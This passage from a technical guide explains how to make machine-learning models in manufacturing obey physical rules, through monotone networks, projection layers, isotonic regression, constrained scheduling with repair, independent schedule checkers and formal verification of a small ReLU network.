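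The curve flattens near the bounds, so training adjusts predictions there slowly. At a raw output of $z = 4$, a small change in $z$ moves the prediction only a fourteenth as much as at $z = 0$. The prediction can approach a bound but never reach it, so the model cannot predict a mass fraction of exactly zero. The bound must also be a physical limit. A wear model capped at the 0.30 mm replacement limit could never predict greater wear, even though a tool can wear past that point.

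### Networks that are monotone in chosen inputs

To guarantee that predicted wear never falls as the cutting force rises, an engineer can restrict the signs of the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through an activation function. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any value in later layers, including the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a formal proof of this. An ordinary network would need a separate proof after training. The paper's networks obtain non-negative weights by squaring unrestricted numbers, which an ordinary training algorithm can adjust freely.

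The restriction can apply to some inputs and not others. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026) describes a model of material damage that is monotone in one input and unrestricted in the other. A wear model could similarly be monotone in force and unrestricted in feed. If the output must never rise as an input increases, the engineer reverses the sign of that input before passing it to the model.

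This structure guarantees the rule about inputs but not the rule about change over time. The linear estimator in the first section had a positive weight on force, but its predicted wear still fell when the operator raised the feed.

How much flexibility the network loses depends on the activation function. A popular choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that ReLU with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions. Wear is often not convex. For example, the tool at the end of the previous section had wear that slowed before it accelerated. If the reading number is the only input, a convex curve must miss at least one of that tool's six wear values by almost 7 µm. That is nearly as large as the typical error of the good milling model in the first section.

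Bounded activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, allow other shapes but put a ceiling on the whole network. Beyond the training data, its predictions level off when they should continue the trend, a weakness that Sartor and colleagues consider important for predictive maintenance. Their solution is to alternate ReLU, which is flat on the left, with its mirror image $\min(0,x)$, which is flat on the right. For example,

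$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(0,\ \alpha x-0.5)+1\bigr)$$

with a positive $\alpha$ starts at 0, rises and levels off at 1, which is not a convex shape. They proved that a network with three hidden layers of this kind can match any non-decreasing function at any finite number of points. ReLU alone also works in a network of at least four layers if every weight is zero or negative. The proofs concern what such networks can represent, so training may still fail to find a good fit.

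### Adding up increments

Monotone networks also lack a useful kind of memory. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), none of them has an internal state that shows how the effect of an input persists, fades or saturates over time. To guarantee the rule along time, a model can predict how much wear each interval adds:

$$\hat w_k=\hat w_{k-1}+\ln(1+e^{z_k}).$$

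No increment is negative, so predicted wear cannot fall, whatever the sensors record. A logged tool change resets the sum.

According to Braun and colleagues, a high-speed milling model by S. Li and colleagues enforces monotonicity through ReLU and restricted updates to its internal state, and was more accurate than unconstrained models. Braun and colleagues also say that a softplus layer in another milling model ensures that predicted wear never decreases. But softplus alone guarantees only that each value is positive, so predicted wear could still fall from 0.17 to 0.16. To guarantee that wear never decreases, the model must also add up the softplus outputs.

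Errors add up as well. A model that overestimates every increment by 1 µm is 100 µm too high after 100 readings, a third of the permitted wear. Independent random errors of 1 µm partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 10 µm. A model that estimates wear afresh at each reading doesn't accumulate errors this way. An increment model also cannot correct an overestimate, because that would require a negative increment. An occasional wear measurement can reset the sum, but the rule then needs an exception for the reset.

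Softplus causes a further problem because it is never exactly zero. Predicted wear creeps upwards while the machine stands idle, unless the program skips idle periods. Zhao and Fink (2025), in *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference*, wanted a rate of damage that is never negative, has an upper limit and is zero when nothing drives it. They chose

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{\tanh x}{1+e^{-\gamma x}}$$

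with a large $\gamma$. This function has an upper limit of 1 and is zero at $x=0$, but it is slightly negative when $x$ is negative. Zhao and Fink acknowledge this and call the effect negligible, giving a value of −0.000034 at $x=-1$ for $\gamma=10$. However, the function is much lower closer to zero, at about −0.028 when $x=-0.13$. A hundred steps at that rate would undo almost three steps of the fastest possible growth. The method inferred hidden damage in a simulated bridge and simulated jet engines more accurately than a model that measured deviations from healthy behaviour. Strictly speaking, though, its monotonicity is not a hard constraint.

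### Moving a prediction to the nearest permitted value

An engineer has to choose these structures before training, but projection can correct the output of any model. It replaces a prediction that breaks the rule with the nearest permitted one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose a model predicts flows of 70 and 50 units an hour through two lines that share a capacity of 100. Projection takes half the excess of 20 from each flow, leaving 60 and 40, and the squared changes add up to 200. Scaling both flows in proportion would give 58.3 and 41.7, and the squared changes would add up to about 206.

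The answer depends on how the engineer measures distance. If the first prediction has a typical error of 2 units and the second 4, it makes sense to divide each squared change by the square of its typical error. The correction then subtracts 4 units from the first flow and 16 from the second, leaving 66 and 34. Outputs in different units need such weights anyway.

Projection never increases the total squared error, measured with the weights used in the projection, if the true values are in the permitted set and the set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. An individual prediction can still get worse. If the true flows are 70 and 30, correcting predictions of 70 and 50 to 60 and 40 reduces the total squared error from 400 to 200, but makes the first prediction, which was correct, wrong by 10.

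Correcting one violation can also cause another. Predicted flows of 110 and 5 exceed the total capacity of 100 by 15. Subtracting 7.5 from each would meet the capacity limit but make the second flow negative. The nearest pair that obeys both rules is 100 and 0. With hundreds of outputs, finding the nearest values that obey every rule requires an algorithm.

### Isotonic regression and the running maximum

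Projection onto the rule that wear never falls has its own name, isotonic regression. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a paper on language models that uses the method, describes it as a least-squares problem. For wear predictions $\hat w_k$, the corrected values $\tilde w_k$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,(\tilde w_k-\hat w_k)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde w_k\ge\tilde w_{k-1}\ \text{for } k=2,\dots,K,$$

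where the $a_k$ are optional weights. The usual method pools neighbouring values that are in the wrong order:

1. Go through the values until one is lower than the one before it.
2. Replace both with their average.
3. If that average is lower than the value before it, include that value in the average too, and repeat until the order is right.

In the six wear predictions from the first section, 0.14 and 0.12 both become 0.13, and 0.18 and 0.17 both become 0.175. The right half of the table below shows the same calculation when a loose cable causes a false prediction of 0.32 mm at reading 3.

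| Reading | Raw (mm) | Isotonic | Running maximum | Raw with spike (mm) | Isotonic | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

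Isotonic regression needs later values. It lowers reading 2 from 0.14 to 0.13 only because reading 3 is low, and the operator has already seen 0.14 by the time reading 3 arrives. Repeating the regression after every reading and displaying the latest value would still break the rule, because the display would show 0.14 and then 0.13.

A live system can instead report the running maximum, which is the highest prediction since the last tool change. It needs no future readings and never falls, but a single false spike stays until a higher prediction replaces it or the tool is changed. In the example, the reported wear is above the 0.30 mm limit from reading 3 onwards, so the plant would discard a tool with less than half its permitted wear. Ordinary noise also pushes the maximum upwards. If a tool hardly wears over 20 readings and the predictions have independent errors of 5 µm, the maximum will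 be about 9 µm too high on average.

Taking the median of the last three predictions before taking the maximum is one way to remove isolated spikes, but it makes the system react later. At reading 6, the system would report 0.18 mm, although the latest prediction is 0.24 mm.

### Projection layers inside a network

A projection layer makes the correction part of the network, so training fits the corrected output to the data. *Πnet*, also written Pinet (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), presents a layer for convex rules. KKT-Hardnet, the method in the refrigerant study *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, handles nonlinear rules, as does the method in *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026). *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) presents a layer for convex rules that keeps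 the output off the boundary of the permitted set.

| Layer | Permitted rules | Guarantee | Reported violation | Time or steps per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | Convex | Exact for equalities; inequalities depend on convergence | At most 0.001 in all 1,000 runs of a small control problem | 5.6 ms for 100 outputs |
| KKT-Hardnet | Linear and nonlinear | Exact for equalities linear in the outputs; otherwise depends on convergence | About 0.00000002 on average in distillation | One formula, or up to 30 steps |
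| HardNet++ | Linear and nonlinear | Depends on convergence | 0.0013 on average and 0.058 at worst for the equations of motion | 500 steps |
| Soft-radial | Convex, with an interior | Exact | None, by construction | 0.76 ms for 11 outputs |

The violations are measured in different units and on different problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "Exact" means that the rule holds to within the computer's rounding error.

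Πnet splits the rules into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the two flows, it would introduce a third quantity $s$, with the equality $s=a+b$ in one set and the limit $s\le100$ in the other. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm then projects onto each set in turn and combines the results to approach the nearest point in both. The program stops after a fixed number of steps at a point that satisfies the equalities, so $s$ always equals $a+b$ but may slightly exceed 100.

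Grontas and colleagues tested the layer on networks trained to solve optimisation problems. On a non-convex problem with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, the network took 6.3 ms, while a conventional solver took about 10 seconds. On small convex problems with 100 variables, the network took 5.5 ms, while a conventional solver took as little as 0.6 ms. A plant that corrects one small prediction at a time therefore has little reason to choose this layer for its speed. Grontas and colleagues also advise against adding the layer only after training, because this can make training unstable or the results worse.

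### The distillation case

KKT-Hardnet is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that the nearest permitted point normally satisfies. If the rules are equalities that are linear in the outputs, written $B\mathbf y=\mathbf b$, the solution is a single formula:

$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\hat{\mathbf y}-B^{\top}(BB^{\top})^{-1}(B\hat{\mathbf y}-\mathbf b).$$

If two flows must add up to exactly 100 and the model predicts a total of 120, the layer again subtracts 10 from each. For nonlinear rules, the layer solves the equations by Newton's method, which repeatedly approximates the curves with straight lines. If the permitted set is not convex, the layer may return a permitted point that is not the nearest one to the model's prediction.

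The distillation experiments show when such a layer helps. The networks predicted nine outputs of a simulated column from the feed flow, the solvent flow and the reflux ratio (the flow of liquid returned to the top of the column divided by the flow drawn off as top product). Four of the six rules were linear in the outputs, and the simulated data satisfied them to about one part in a billion. Enforcing those four rules gave a mean squared error on validation data 23 percent lower than that of an unconstrained network.

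Enforcing all six rules, as in the comparison in the first section, raised the error from about 0.00000004 to 0.11. The two extra rules were balances for the individual refrigerants. The paper notes that raw data may not satisfy the known physics, in which case an unconstrained network fits the data more closely. The higher error may also come from a mix-up of units, since the paper lists the flows in kilograms per hour but uses mole fractions for the feed. An engineer should check the rules against the training data before enforcing them.

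A second case was the blending of three feeds with different sulphur contents, where the sulphur limits were inequalities. The layer reduced the mean violation from 551 to about 0.00001 but increased the mean squared error by 36 percent.

### Guarantees that depend on convergence

HardNet++ also approximates nonlinear rules with straight lines, but it takes deliberately shortened steps:

$$\mathbf y_{k+1}=\mathbf y_k-J^{\top}(JJ^{\top}+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\mathbf r(\mathbf y_k).$$

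Here $\mathbf r$ is the size of each violation, $J$ describes how small changes in the outputs change the violations, and $\varepsilon$ is the damping that shortens the step. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the value used in the experiment, flows of 70 and 50 become 61.3 and 41.3 after one step. The excess falls from 20 to 2.6, then to 0.34 and 0.04 over the next two steps, but never reaches zero.

Goertzen and colleagues proved that the violations shrink exponentially if the rules are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough, and the method cannot get stuck at a point where no small change reduces the violations. The last condition may be hard to verify for a real process.

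The task was to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. Across 100 starting positions, the average violation was small for every type of rule, but after 500 steps the largest violation of the equations of motion was still 0.058, compared with 0.209 for a network trained with a penalty. An older method, DC3, satisfied those equations exactly, but its largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.066, compared with 0.006 for the layer. A plant that uses a layer of this kind still needs to check the final output.

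### Staying inside the boundary

Ordinary projection can make training harder. If two outputs must sum to 100, for example, it changes the raw predictions (70, 50) and (80, 60) to the same corrected output, (60, 40), so training receives no signal about which raw prediction is better.

Soft-radial projection maps different raw outputs to different results. It draws a line to the raw output from an anchor, a fixed point well inside the permitted set. If the raw output is outside the set, the method finds where the line crosses the boundary. It then moves the result part way back towards the anchor. With an anchor of 40 and 40, the line to 70 and 50 crosses the capacity limit at 55 and 45. A contraction factor of 0.82 would give final flows of 52.3 and 44.1.

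The method also changes predictions that were already permitted. The same contraction function, which uses a factor of 0.4 nearer the anchor, would change flows of 50 and 45 to 44 and 42. Schneider and Kuhn therefore intend the layer for training the whole network, not for correcting a finished model. The layer also cannot predict a value exactly at its limit, such as the output of a plant running at full capacity.

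In their tests, the method chose investment portfolios with a better ratio of return to risk than ordinary projection did (0.70 against 0.44). It was also faster, taking 0.76 ms instead of 5.81 ms. When they used it to distribute vehicles for a ride-sharing service, it met 84 percent of demand, compared with 72 percent for ordinary projection. Three other constraint methods also reached 84 percent, so avoiding the boundary was not essential to that result.

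None of the four layers was tested on a physical plant in the studies described here. The closest case, distillation, used simulated data. Πnet and soft-radial projection also cannot be used to decide which of two jobs should go first on a machine, because the two orders form separate sets of permitted schedules. Repairing a schedule therefore requires other methods.

### How a correction can hide a fault

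The main objection to all these methods is that correcting a prediction can hide a fault in the sensor or the model. Suppose a force sensor comes loose after reading 6 in the earlier wear example, and the raw predictions drop from 0.24 mm to about 0.05 mm. The running maximum stays at 0.24 mm, so the operator sees a steady value below the replacement limit while the tool wears past it. Without the correction, the sudden drop would have revealed the fault.

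Checking only for violations can also fail to reveal that the rule itself is false. In another test of KKT-Hardnet, the data followed $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, but the layer enforced $y\le x$, which is false almost everywhere in that range. The average violation was one part in a billion, but the mean squared error was 0.99, compared with 0.03 for an unconstrained network. The errors differ by a factor of about 36, although the paper calls them comparable.

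The usual reply is to log the raw prediction $\hat y$ and the size of the correction, $|\tilde y-\hat y|$, next to the corrected value $\tilde y$. In the example with the loose sensor, the correction jumps from 0 to about 0.19 mm and stays there, which is easy to detect. A correction that grows slowly may point to a drifting sensor, and one that is large only for a certain material may mean that the rule does not apply to that material. *Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) applies isotonic regression to estimated probabilities. Its corrections should be small when there is enough data, because the estimates become monotonic by themselves as the data grow, but more data from a broken sensor would not make the correction smaller.

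If the correction was active during training, the training loss depended only on the corrected output. Raw predictions of 80 and 60 may then be normal for a healthy plant, even though they break the capacity rule by 40. Soft-radial projection also changes predictions that already obey the rule. To interpret the log, the engineer therefore has to compare each correction with those on healthy machines that were not in the training data.

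Some faults produce no correction. For example, a sensor that reads too high makes predicted wear rise too fast, which the monotonicity rule permits. Increment models and monotone networks never produce a raw output that breaks the rule, so there is none to log. For these models, an engineer can run an unconstrained estimator on the same data and record how far the two predictions differ, although a fault in a sensor that both models use may distort both predictions equally.

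## Capacity and order in schedules made with learned models

A production schedule gives every operation a machine and a start time. An operation is one step of a job, such as milling a housing, and a job usually needs several operations in a fixed order. Learned models can supply the durations that a scheduling program uses, or propose parts of the schedule. Either way, the finished schedule has to obey rules that link many predictions.

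### The rules of a schedule

If a machine holds one part at a time, two operations $a$ and $b$ on it, with start times $s$ and durations $p$, must satisfy

$$s_b\ge s_a+p_a\quad\text{or}\quad s_a\ge s_b+p_b.$$

This rule is harder to enforce than a capacity limit on two flows because either operation can go first. If both operations last 20 minutes, they can start at minutes 0 and 20 in either order. The average of these two valid schedules starts both operations at minute 10, which is impossible. This is why the projection layers in the previous section cannot choose an order.

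Real plants add further rules. Balatsos, Liakos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, wrote them down for a site that makes tablets and other solid medicines. Their program uses a conventional solver and no learned model, but a learned one would face the same rules. Besides keeping each job's operations in order, a schedule must meet two conditions:

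- no operation runs during a weekend, a holiday or planned maintenance;
- if $b$ directly follows $a$ on a machine, then $s_b\ge s_a+p_a+\kappa_{ab}$, where $\kappa_{ab}$ is the cleaning time between them.

The cleaning time depends on both products, $a$ and $b$, and can also depend on their order. As written, the last rule requires only a long enough gap between operations. If one operation ends on Friday evening and the next starts on Monday morning, the schedule satisfies the rule even if nobody cleans the machine over the weekend.

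Setups also reduce how much a line can produce. Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, model a production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. If a machine makes 60 parts an hour and spends one hour of an eight-hour shift on a setup, its average rate drops to 52.5 parts an hour. To test whether the line can meet a week's demand, they use a simplified problem that treats the week as one interval and lets machines divide their time freely between part types. No schedule can meet a demand that fails this test, but a demand that passes may also be impossible to meet, because the test ignores setup time. For example, a machine that makes 100 parts a day of either of two types could produce 250 of each in five days only if the changeover took no time.

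Matei and Zhenirovskyy also trained a classifier to predict the result of this test for machines that have slowed down. It was right in 90 percent of cases. The class sizes in their results differ between models, although the test points should be the same, which suggests that the predicted and true labels were swapped. If so, about 16 percent of the conditions that the classifier accepted failed the test.

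### Why small errors break a schedule

Good schedules leave little idle time, so many operations start as soon as the machine becomes free. Suppose ten operations run back to back on one machine, and a model predicts their start times with small, independent errors. The predictions avoid every overlap only if each error is at least as large as the one before it. The probability that ten random errors fall in that order is $1/10!$, or about one in 3.6 million. Making the model more accurate shortens the overlaps but does not change this probability. Correcting an overlap delays the next operation on the machine and the next operation of the same job, which may be on another machine.

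In *Fast Approximations for Job Shop Scheduling*, Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021) trained an ordinary neural network to predict start times by minimising the squared error. Its schedules were often close to the correct total length, but the network had learned to shorten them by letting tasks overlap. Comparing only the total lengths would not have revealed this fault.

### Masks and fixed decoders

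One remedy is to build the schedule one operation at a time and let the model choose only from permitted operations. A mask marks an operation as eligible once the previous operation in its job has been scheduled. The model picks an eligible operation, and the program starts it as soon as its machine is free and the job's previous operation has ended. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a critical review whose 2026 version covers work up to August of that year, gives a 2020 job-shop method by Zhang and colleagues as an example.

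The review also describes a mask in a display factory, which used a learned scheduler for its photolithography machines for a year. The scheduler made about 480 decisions a day during the four months with published results. The mask was a set of filters that removed unavailable actions before the model chose. A second program compared the model's proposal with one from a conventional rule and picked the better, so the results do not isolate the effect of the filters.

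A mask checks only the next step. If jobs have strict deadlines, a series of permitted choices can leave only choices that miss one. The program then has to go back and change an earlier decision.

A fixed decoder lets the model give its whole answer at once. In a method by Jeon and colleagues that the review cites, a network assigns a priority to every operation. List scheduling, a standard procedure, then repeatedly takes the available operation with the highest priority and starts it as early as the rules allow. Random priorities would also produce a valid schedule, though probably a long one. Kotary and colleagues found that even a simple priority rule, always choosing the shortest task, gave schedules between about three and nine times as long as a commercial solver's on 11 benchmark problems.

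Masks and decoders enforce only the rules programmed into them. A decoder that doesn't account for cleaning times will produce schedules that leave no time for cleaning, whatever priorities it receives.

### Repairing a predicted schedule

Kotary and colleagues let their network break the rules and repaired the result. Their problems had 200 to 600 tasks, each with a fixed machine. The method has three steps:

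1. The network predicts a start time for every task from the tasks' durations.
2. The program sorts the tasks on each machine by their predicted midpoints.
3. A linear program finds the shortest schedule that keeps this order and the order within each job.

Once the order on a machine is fixed, the "or" disappears from the rule, and the remaining problem is easy. The repair never took more than 30 milliseconds. (An engineer who copies the method should check the second step. The paper's formula is half the sum of the start time and the duration, which sorts tasks by when they finish, not by their midpoints.)

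Training penalized the network for overlaps and wrongly ordered tasks, and the penalty weights grew while violations remained. The network's structure also grouped tasks by job and by machine. Together, these changes reduced the average overlap by a factor of 2.6 to 18 compared with the ordinary network, but did not eliminate it. The table compares the finished schedules with those that IBM's CP Optimizer found in 30 minutes.

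| Method | Extra schedule length, range over 11 problems |
|---|---|
| Network with penalties, then repair | −0.5% to 8% |
| Ordinary network, then repair | 11% to 29% |
| Best of five simple priority rules | 25% to 79% |

All these schedules obey the encoded rules, so the comparison shows how much quality can vary among valid schedules. The negative values mean the repaired schedule was slightly shorter than the solver's, which was possible because the solver's schedule was not always optimal after 30 minutes.

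However, the test varied only the speed of the machines. For each benchmark, the researchers generated 5,000 variants by slowing machines by up to 50 percent, and used four-fifths of them for training. The results do not show how the network would perform if the plant introduced a new product that visits the machines in a different order. Solving all 5,000 variants, for up to half an hour each, can also take 2,500 hours.

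### When the predicted order is impossible

The orders predicted for different machines can contradict each other. Suppose job 1 needs machine A and then B, while job 2 needs B and then A. If the predictions put job 2 first on A and job 1 first on B, neither job can start. Job 1 must wait for job 2 to finish on A, but job 2 cannot use A until it has finished on B, where it must wait for job 1. No start times satisfy these orders, so the linear program has no solution.

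A loop like this can arise only if the times used for sorting put some job's own tasks in the wrong order. For such cases, Kotary and colleagues provide a fallback that ignores the predicted machine orders. It repeatedly looks at the next task of each job, schedules the one with the earliest predicted start, and postpones the predicted starts of any tasks this delays. It cannot create a loop because it never schedules a task before its predecessor. None of their tests triggered the fallback, so the results don't show how good its schedules are.

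Repair by search can handle much larger problems. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write scheduling programs. One program, which itself uses no learned predictions, starts from a schedule that keeps each job's operations in order but double-books machines, then shifts operations until no conflicts remain. On a problem with 100,000 operations, it found a schedule of 525,515 time units in 30 minutes on 16 processor cores. With the same time and cores, the commercial solvers Hexaly and CP Optimizer found longer schedules of 539,566 and 543,034 time units.

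### Letting a solver complete a learned proposal

*Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network for only part of the schedule. It addresses problems in which several machines can perform each operation. A conventional rolling-horizon method plans the next batch of operations, carries out the first few, then plans again with new operations added. Much of this planning is repetitive, because many operations keep the same machine from one plan to the next.

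The network predicts which operations will keep their machine, and the program fixes those assignments. The CP-SAT solver then chooses machines for the remaining operations and start times for all operations. Because the network does not predict the order of operations, it cannot cause the kind of loop described above.

| Operations | Conventional: solving time, schedule length | With the network: solving time, schedule length |
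|---|---|---|
| 600 | 244 s, 1,558 | 126 s, 1,513 |
| 800 | 348 s, 2,103 | 160 s, 2,015 |
| 1,200 | 545 s, 3,136 | 259 s, 3,011 |
| 2,000 | 862 s, 5,207 | 473 s, 4,982 |

The network cut solving time by 45 to 54 percent, and the schedules were 3 to 4 percent shorter. For the largest problems, the researchers reused a network trained on 1,200 operations. Reusing old plans does not fully explain the gain. When the researchers gave CP-SAT the previous assignments as hints that it could overwrite, the solver took 716 seconds on the largest problems.

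If the network wrongly fixes an assignment, the schedule still obeys the encoded rules but may be longer, because the solver can't move the operation to a better machine. If it fails to fix one that would not have changed, the solver does unnecessary work. Wrong fixes can add a lot of delay. In one test with 1,600 operations, the total delay nearly quadrupled when the researchers fixed the first 40 percent of the repeated operations without using a network, but fell by 13 percent when they used the network.

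Li and colleagues also simulated two common disturbances. When the program had only rough estimates of the durations of later operations, the saving in solving time dropped from 39 to 25 percent. When machines broke down, the program made a new plan at each failure and each recovery, and the network still cut solving time by 37 to 52 percent. These experiments used generated problems, so they do not show how well the method works during breakdowns in a real plant.

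### A missing setup rule

Suppose one machine has a 40-minute job that starts at minute 0, and a model predicts that a 20-minute job will start at minute 30, so the two overlap for 10 minutes. A repair that keeps their order moves the second job to minute 40, and it finishes at minute 60. This removes the overlap, but the schedule is still impossible if the second job must finish before minute 60.

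Suppose an operator needs 15 minutes to set up the machine between the jobs, but nobody encoded this rule. In practice, the second job cannot start before minute 55.

| Schedule | First job | Second job | Overlap | Time left for setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0–40 | 30–50 | 10 min | None |
| Repaired without the setup rule | 0–40 | 40–60 | None | None |
| Repaired with the setup rule | 0–40 | 55–75 | None | 15 min |

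A solver would correctly report the schedule in the second row as valid and as short as possible, because it meets all the rules the solver was given. On the shop floor, the second job would start 15 minutes late, and so might every job that depends on it.

The missing rule can also change which order is best. If the setup takes only 5 minutes when the 20-minute job goes first, that job can run from 0 to 20 and the other from 25 to 65. This schedule is 10 minutes shorter than the one in the third row. A repair that keeps the predicted order cannot produce this schedule, even with the correct setup times.

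Balatsos and colleagues report that the reference plans from the medicine site's own planning system left out some of the shop-floor rules.

### Four kinds of evidence

Liu and colleagues separate the evidence for a scheduling system into four categories, which the two-job example can illustrate.

| Category | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Does the finished schedule obey the stated rules? | The jobs do not overlap, and the setup fits between them |
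| Performance | How good is the schedule? | It takes 75 minutes, although 65 is possible |
| Applicability | Does the evidence cover the present situation? | Tests with 15-minute setups say little about a new product that needs an hour |
| Recovery | What happens if a check fails or no schedule is ready in time? | A planner starts the jobs by a simple rule |

Evidence in one category is easily mistaken for evidence in another. A solver may prove that 75 minutes is the best possible length, but if a learned model has already fixed the order, the proof applies only to schedules with that order. Kotary and colleagues' fallback falls under recovery, where an untested procedure is weak evidence. The review found more descriptions of fallbacks and human intervention than evidence that a complete recovery works in time.

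The representative systems relied on masks, decoders or solvers that apply the rules as they build the schedule to keep it feasible. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence that any of these systems had an independently implemented checker for the finished schedule. A Seagate chip factory reported automatic validation, but its published account does not establish that a separate program checked each schedule. Liu and colleagues chose their 148 works to cover a range of designs, so their finding cannot show how rare such checkers are in industry.

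### An independent checker

A final checker takes a finished schedule and tests it against the plant's rules, without trying to improve it. This is much easier than finding a good schedule, so the program can be short enough for a person to review. *R-ConstraintBench*, a set of scheduling tests for language models, includes a program of this kind. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025) tests the order of tasks, the use of each resource at every time step, downtime, time windows and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. For a factory, the checker should confirm that:

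- every required operation appears exactly once, with its full duration;
- each operation is on a machine that can perform it;
- each operation starts after its predecessor ends, including any transport or waiting time;
- no machine, operator or tool exceeds its capacity at any time;
- setups and cleaning fit between operations and take place when staff are available;
- the schedule respects maintenance, holidays, release times and strict deadlines;
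- the reported finishing time matches the schedule.

The first test matters because a program could otherwise satisfy all the rules about overlap and order by leaving out a difficult job.

The checker should not share code with the scheduler, because a fault in shared code affects both. In the medicine plant's program, a function looks up each cleaning time and uses a default if the table has no entry for that pair of products. If the default is too short, a checker that calls the same function will approve a schedule that leaves too little time for cleaning. A checker with its own code for reading the plant's original tables could report the missing entry. The verifier in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) works from the original problem data, shares no code with the solver and ignores the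 solver's report of success.

Albrecht and colleagues also wrote separate checkers, which rejected all the deliberately corrupted schedules used to test them. For one type of problem, the checker uses exact fractions because some travel times include half units. This avoids rounding errors that could hide a small overlap or produce a false one.

Their study shows that even published results are worth checking. In problems where vehicles carry parts between machines, they found two published schedules that assigned an operation to a machine that could not perform it. Four other published results were shorter than a proven minimum for the public data files, so either the schedules were invalid or the researchers had used different data. A plant can easily apply the same test. In the two-job example, the work takes 60 minutes and the shortest setup takes 5, so any schedule shorter than 65 minutes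 must be wrong.

A separately written checker will miss the same errors as the scheduler if both use the same incomplete list of rules. If the checker's programmer had also overlooked the 15-minute setup, the checker would have accepted the schedule that starts the second job at minute 40. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 planning tasks with hidden checkers, which gave no credit to a plan that broke a hard rule. Missed operational rules were among the agents' main weaknesses. Someone who knows the shop floor should therefore write the checker's rules without copying them from the scheduler.

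Running the checker on records of completed work can expose errors in these rules. If it rejects something the plant did, a rule is too strict or the record is wrong. A missing rule is harder to spot because the checker accepts the records, but a gap of at least 15 minutes at every changeover between two products would suggest a missing setup rule.

The checker also cannot test whether the predicted durations are correct. If a job predicted to take 40 minutes takes 50, a schedule that passed every test will still run late, and staff can discover this only by monitoring the work as it happens.

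## Proving that a rule holds over a whole range of inputs

A network that is monotone by construction obeys its rule on every input, but many plants already use models without such a guarantee. *Formal verification* can check these models using a program called a solver, which either proves that the model obeys a rule for every input in a stated range or returns a counterexample, an input or pair of inputs that breaks the rule. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

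### A network that passes its tests

Consider a small network that predicts flank wear, in tenths of a millimetre, from a cutting force $t$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(t)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.8),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The second term is zero up to $t=0.8$, so the prediction rises with a slope of 2 and reaches 1.6. Beyond that point the slope is $2-3=-1$, and the prediction drops to 1.4 at $t=1$. The network therefore breaks the rule that wear never decreases as force increases.

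Test data that stop at 0.8 can't reveal this fault, however many measurements there are. A metamorphic test finds it only if an altered input exceeds 0.8. A solver that searches the whole range returns a counterexample such as $t=0.8$ and $t=1$, where predicted wear falls from 0.16 to 0.14 mm.

If a model has only one input, an engineer could see a rule violation on a graph. Solvers become useful when a model has several inputs and a violation can lie between the points of any test set small enough to run.

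### Encoding the network for an optimiser

Mixed-integer encoding rewrites a network as linear inequalities plus variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive. Its output $y$ satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,b,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-b),$$

where $b$ is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Setting $b=1$ forces $y=z$, and setting $b=0$ forces $y=0$. A standard optimisation program can then find the smallest or largest prediction in the range.

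To check monotonicity, the program looks for the smallest slope. In the example, the slope is $2b_1-3b_2$:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Slope | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Only at $t=0$ |
| On | Off | 2 | $t$ from 0 to 0.8 |
| On | On | −1 | $t$ from 0.8 to 1 |
| Off | On | −3 | Nowhere |

The smallest slope that occurs is −1, so the rule fails. If it were zero or more, the network would obey the rule throughout the range. Without the inequalities that tie $b_1$ and $b_2$ to $t$, the program would report the impossible slope of −3.

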